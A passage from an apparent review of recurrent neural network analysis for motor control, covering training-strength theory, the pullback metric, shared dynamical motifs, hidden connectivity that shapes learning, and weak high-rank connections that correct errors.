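Ordinary training starts from random connections and may leave much of that randomness in place. Clark and colleagues, whose parameter γ controls how strongly training reshapes the connections, also derived a theory of the activity that results. It describes the network by the similarity of its rates at each pair of times, averaged over all units:

C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ(t) rᵢ(t′)

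In the limit of a very large network that fits its target exactly, C minimizes

S(C) + (γ²/2) tr(C⁻¹C_y)

S comes from the theory of random networks and favors the activity that random connections would produce. C_y is the corresponding similarity matrix for the target output, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The term with γ is large when the target contains a pattern over time that is weak in the network. Suppose C and C_y are built from the same patterns, and one pattern has a strength of 1 in the target and 0.01 in the network. That pattern adds 50γ² to the term, but only 5γ² if its strength in the network rises to 0.1. This reduction grows with γ, so a larger γ pushes training more strongly to build the pattern into the activity.

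The theory also explains why units can look disordered even when the population follows a definite rule. Each unit's activity is drawn independently from the same distribution of time courses. With random connections, the total input to a unit follows a Gaussian distribution. Training gives more weight to time courses useful for the task.

Clark and colleagues showed the two extremes by training networks of 2,500 units, without input, on a single cycle of a sine wave and a second wave shifted in phase. All the networks learned the cycle accurately. At small γ, each unit's activity fluctuated smoothly but irregularly, and the networks became chaotic when they ran beyond the trained period. At large γ, the units followed flattened sine waves that differed only in phase, and the networks kept producing the rhythm. The γ needed for a lasting rhythm increased with the strength of the initial random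 connections.

In the networks that produced muscle activity for 27 reaches, a small γ gave many units nearly the same time course for every reach, especially when the random initial connections were weak. As γ increased, the units responded more differently to different reaches. At intermediate γ, the spread of these differences was most like that of recorded motor cortex neurons, and the population-level match was also best. When the initial connections were strong, larger values of γ made the units differ more between reaches than the neurons did. Training can therefore make a network more like motor cortex without giving its units orderly tuning.

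The comparison used one monkey and relied on trained networks, because nobody can yet solve the theory's equations for the reaching task. The theory does suggest how low-rank structure could coexist with so much disorder. In a network of 1,024 units, a typical random connection has a size of around 0.03, and learning changes it by around 0.001. Because these changes are coordinated across units, together they can still strongly affect the latent variables. Clark and colleagues infer that the trained matrix is approximately a random matrix plus a low-rank correction.

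### How representations warp over time

Low-rank analysis starts from the connections. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) instead starts from the input variables and follows how the network spreads them out or squeezes them together in state space.

Let p be a variable that determines the input, such as the direction of a target. Run the network with p and again with a slightly different value. The sensitivity a(t) = ∂x/∂p is the difference between the two hidden states at time t, divided by the difference in p. For the standard network equation, it obeys

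τ da/dt = −a + J D a + B ∂u/∂p

where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes h′(x). The sensitivity starts at zero if the initial state does not depend on p. This is a linearization, but around the path the network actually takes, so it requires no fixed point.

The measure of warping is

G(t) = a(t)·a(t)

If a change of 0.1 in p moves the hidden state by 0.2, G is 4. If the same change later moves it by only 0.02, G falls to 0.04, so the network has compressed p. With several variables, G becomes a matrix whose entries are the products aᵢ·aⱼ, and time can be one of those variables. Mathematicians call this matrix a pullback metric because it carries distances in state space back to the input variables.

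Pellegrino and Chadwick applied it to a network that had to report the sign of one of two noisy inputs, depending on context. At first, the network was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time of the decision, it had compressed the irrelevant input, and changing that input no longer affected the output.

In another task, a network received two angles in sequence and had to output them in the same order after a delay. During the delay, its states formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with each angle corresponding to one direction around it. While the network output one angle, it compressed its representation of the other, and the readout was aligned with the representation of the angle being output.

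Neither task is motor-like, so it is unknown whether a controller compresses variables in the same way. The second task is closer to motor control, since a network that reaches to two remembered targets must also use them one at a time. In such a network, the measure could show when each target starts and stops affecting the hidden state.

G depends on the scale of each unit, so it has to be interpreted together with the readout. If p is the phase of the two-unit oscillator and the activity follows a circle of radius 1, G is 1 at every phase. In the version whose second unit is ten times as active, G varies between 1 and 100 over each cycle, although the output and the mechanism are the same. Pellegrino and Chadwick avoid part of this problem by also measuring how changes in the inputs affect the output. They acknowledge that different networks can have identical geometry.

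### Shared dynamical motifs

If a network that performs many tasks uses the same piece of dynamics whenever a task requires a particular operation, researchers can treat that piece as a unit of explanation, much as others treat a feature.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks. The networks received directions on a circle and usually had to respond with a direction, such as the direction of an eye movement. Some tasks required a delay, some required a response in the opposite direction (an "anti" response), and some required a judgment about categories. A constant rule input identified the task.

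In a simple memory task, the hidden state moved during the delay to an approximate ring of fixed points, and its position on the ring stored the remembered direction. The ring lay in the null space of the readout, so this position did not affect the output. When the signal to withhold the response switched off, the ring rotated so that the position determined the output. A description of this motif therefore specifies both a variable, the remembered direction, and how the network stores it and converts it into a response.

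To test whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input of one into that of the other:

u = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B

The researchers raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted a motif as shared if the relevant fixed points moved smoothly without appearing, vanishing or changing stability. By this test, memory tasks shared a ring, and two category tasks shared the fixed points that separate the categories. A delayed anti task and an immediate response task did not share their response to the stimulus, because the relevant fixed point jumped between distant locations and changed stability. Larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

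Interventions provide stronger evidence than the smooth transitions do. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units that was active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with such responses. The ring could no longer turn far enough to drive the output. The motifs occupied distinct groups of units in networks with non-negative rates, but similar motifs were spread across the population in networks with tanh units. A search for specialized units would have missed them in the tanh networks.

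The researchers also tested whether a network could reuse motifs in a new task. They trained networks on a delayed anti task and a memory task, froze all the weights, and then trained only a new rule input for a memory task with an anti response. The networks learned this task about as quickly as networks that had practiced all 14 other tasks. Networks without earlier practice on anti responses learned much more slowly or failed. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) builds on this result with a model whose separate modules each learn one reusable computation.

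Silencing the units in these motifs shows that the network uses them, a test that decoded variables often fail. But it does not show that the rest of the network treats a position on the ring as a particular direction. Swapping positions on the ring between trials would test that more directly.

The interpolation test is also limited. A jump along one path between two inputs does not prove that the motifs are separate, because another path might connect them smoothly. Researchers also cannot yet replace detailed analysis with a quick measurement. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) again finds a ring-like memory in a 15-task network, using a measure of how the input changes the effects of learning. But the paper states that this measure cannot establish reuse without a dynamical analysis of each task.

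The 15 tasks did not involve limit cycles, complex output patterns or continuously changing feedback, which are central to many motor tasks. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) comes closer to such tasks by training one recurrent network to produce several movements, with small added modules, called adapters, that adjust its dynamics for each one. The network's activity occupied different subspaces for different movements but shared dynamics related to how the body moved. Two movements can therefore share a mechanism even if a probe fitted to one fails on the other. The paper does not establish which part of this arrangement allows the network to reuse what it has learned.

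### Connections that activity does not reveal

Low-dimensional descriptions can leave out differences in connectivity that affect how a network learns. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analyzed linear networks with rank-one connectivity J = m nᵀ/N, one input weight vector B and one readout weight vector W. The latent equations and the output depend on only four overlaps: n·m, n·B, W·m and W·B. Six other quantities (m·B, W·n and the squared lengths of the four vectors) do not affect the output.

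These six overlaps still influence learning. For example, when m·B and W·n are zero, gradient descent changes the overlap n·m at a rate proportional to ‖m‖² + ‖n‖². Ger and Barak constructed two networks that had the same four visible overlaps but differed in at least one of the other six. Their latent activity and outputs were identical, even with noisy inputs. When both networks were trained on the same task, only one network's error plateaued for a while.

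Some of these hidden differences depend on the training method. If m and n both start with a squared length of 1, doubling m and halving n leaves J unchanged but raises ‖m‖² + ‖n‖² from 2 to 4.25. The overlap then changes more than twice as fast during training, because m and n are adjusted separately. If training adjusted the entries of J directly, as it does in most motor networks, this difference would disappear.

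A complete recording would reveal other differences. The hidden state is κm plus a multiple of B, so its size depends on the lengths of m and B and on the overlap between them. It does not reveal the lengths of n and W in this way, but in an artificial network we can look at the weights. The objection is more serious for brains, where matching latent dynamics would not show that a model has the right connections or would learn in the same way.

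The hidden quantities can also preserve a record of earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks. The two networks in each pair started identical, learned different tasks, and then learned the same one. After the researchers added a little noise to the overlaps, a classifier could still identify the earlier task from the hidden overlaps but not from the overlaps that determine the output. Networks pretrained to control an arm might likewise differ in ways that appear only when they have to adapt.

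### Weak connections and precision

Even when a few latent variables explain what a network is doing, they may not explain how it does so accurately. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train networks to move along a simulated track and stop in a reward zone. On some trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out its own position by adding up its speed over time.

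The two largest principal components of the activity tracked location, and the network used them. When the researchers fixed these components at their values for a place far from the reward zone, the network did not stop anywhere, but it stopped all along the track when they were fixed at their values for the zone. By the standards of the earlier sections, this is good evidence that the two components represent location.

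Hawes and Nolan then wrote J as a sum of products, ordered from strongest to weakest, and deleted the weaker ones. The two strongest products generated most of the activity that tracked location. Five were enough for the network to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%. It needed more than 128 to cope with new speeds on trials without a cue.

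The weak products corrected errors. After a sudden change in speed, the network's estimate of its location was wrong, and the full network corrected it at the next time step. When the researchers reduced the connection matrix to rank two just before that step, the error remained. Networks trained to navigate a two-dimensional maze showed the same effect.

This result is compatible with that of Clark and colleagues, who could remove a single eigenvalue from the random-looking part of their matrix with almost no effect. If 200 weak products each supply 0.5% of a correction, deleting one will hardly matter, but deleting them all will remove the correction. Single deletions therefore can't show that the weak part of the connectivity is unimportant.

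The need for 224 products may partly reflect the method. Deleting products from a finished network disturbs connections that were all trained together, and a network trained with a low rank from the start might correct its errors with fewer products. The tasks also required navigation rather than muscle control, but a motor network that relies on feedback has to correct errors too. A reduced model of such a network could reproduce its ordinary movements but omit the corrections. Researchers should therefore compare the reduced model with the full network at untrained speeds and after sudden pushes, as well as on the movements used to build the model.
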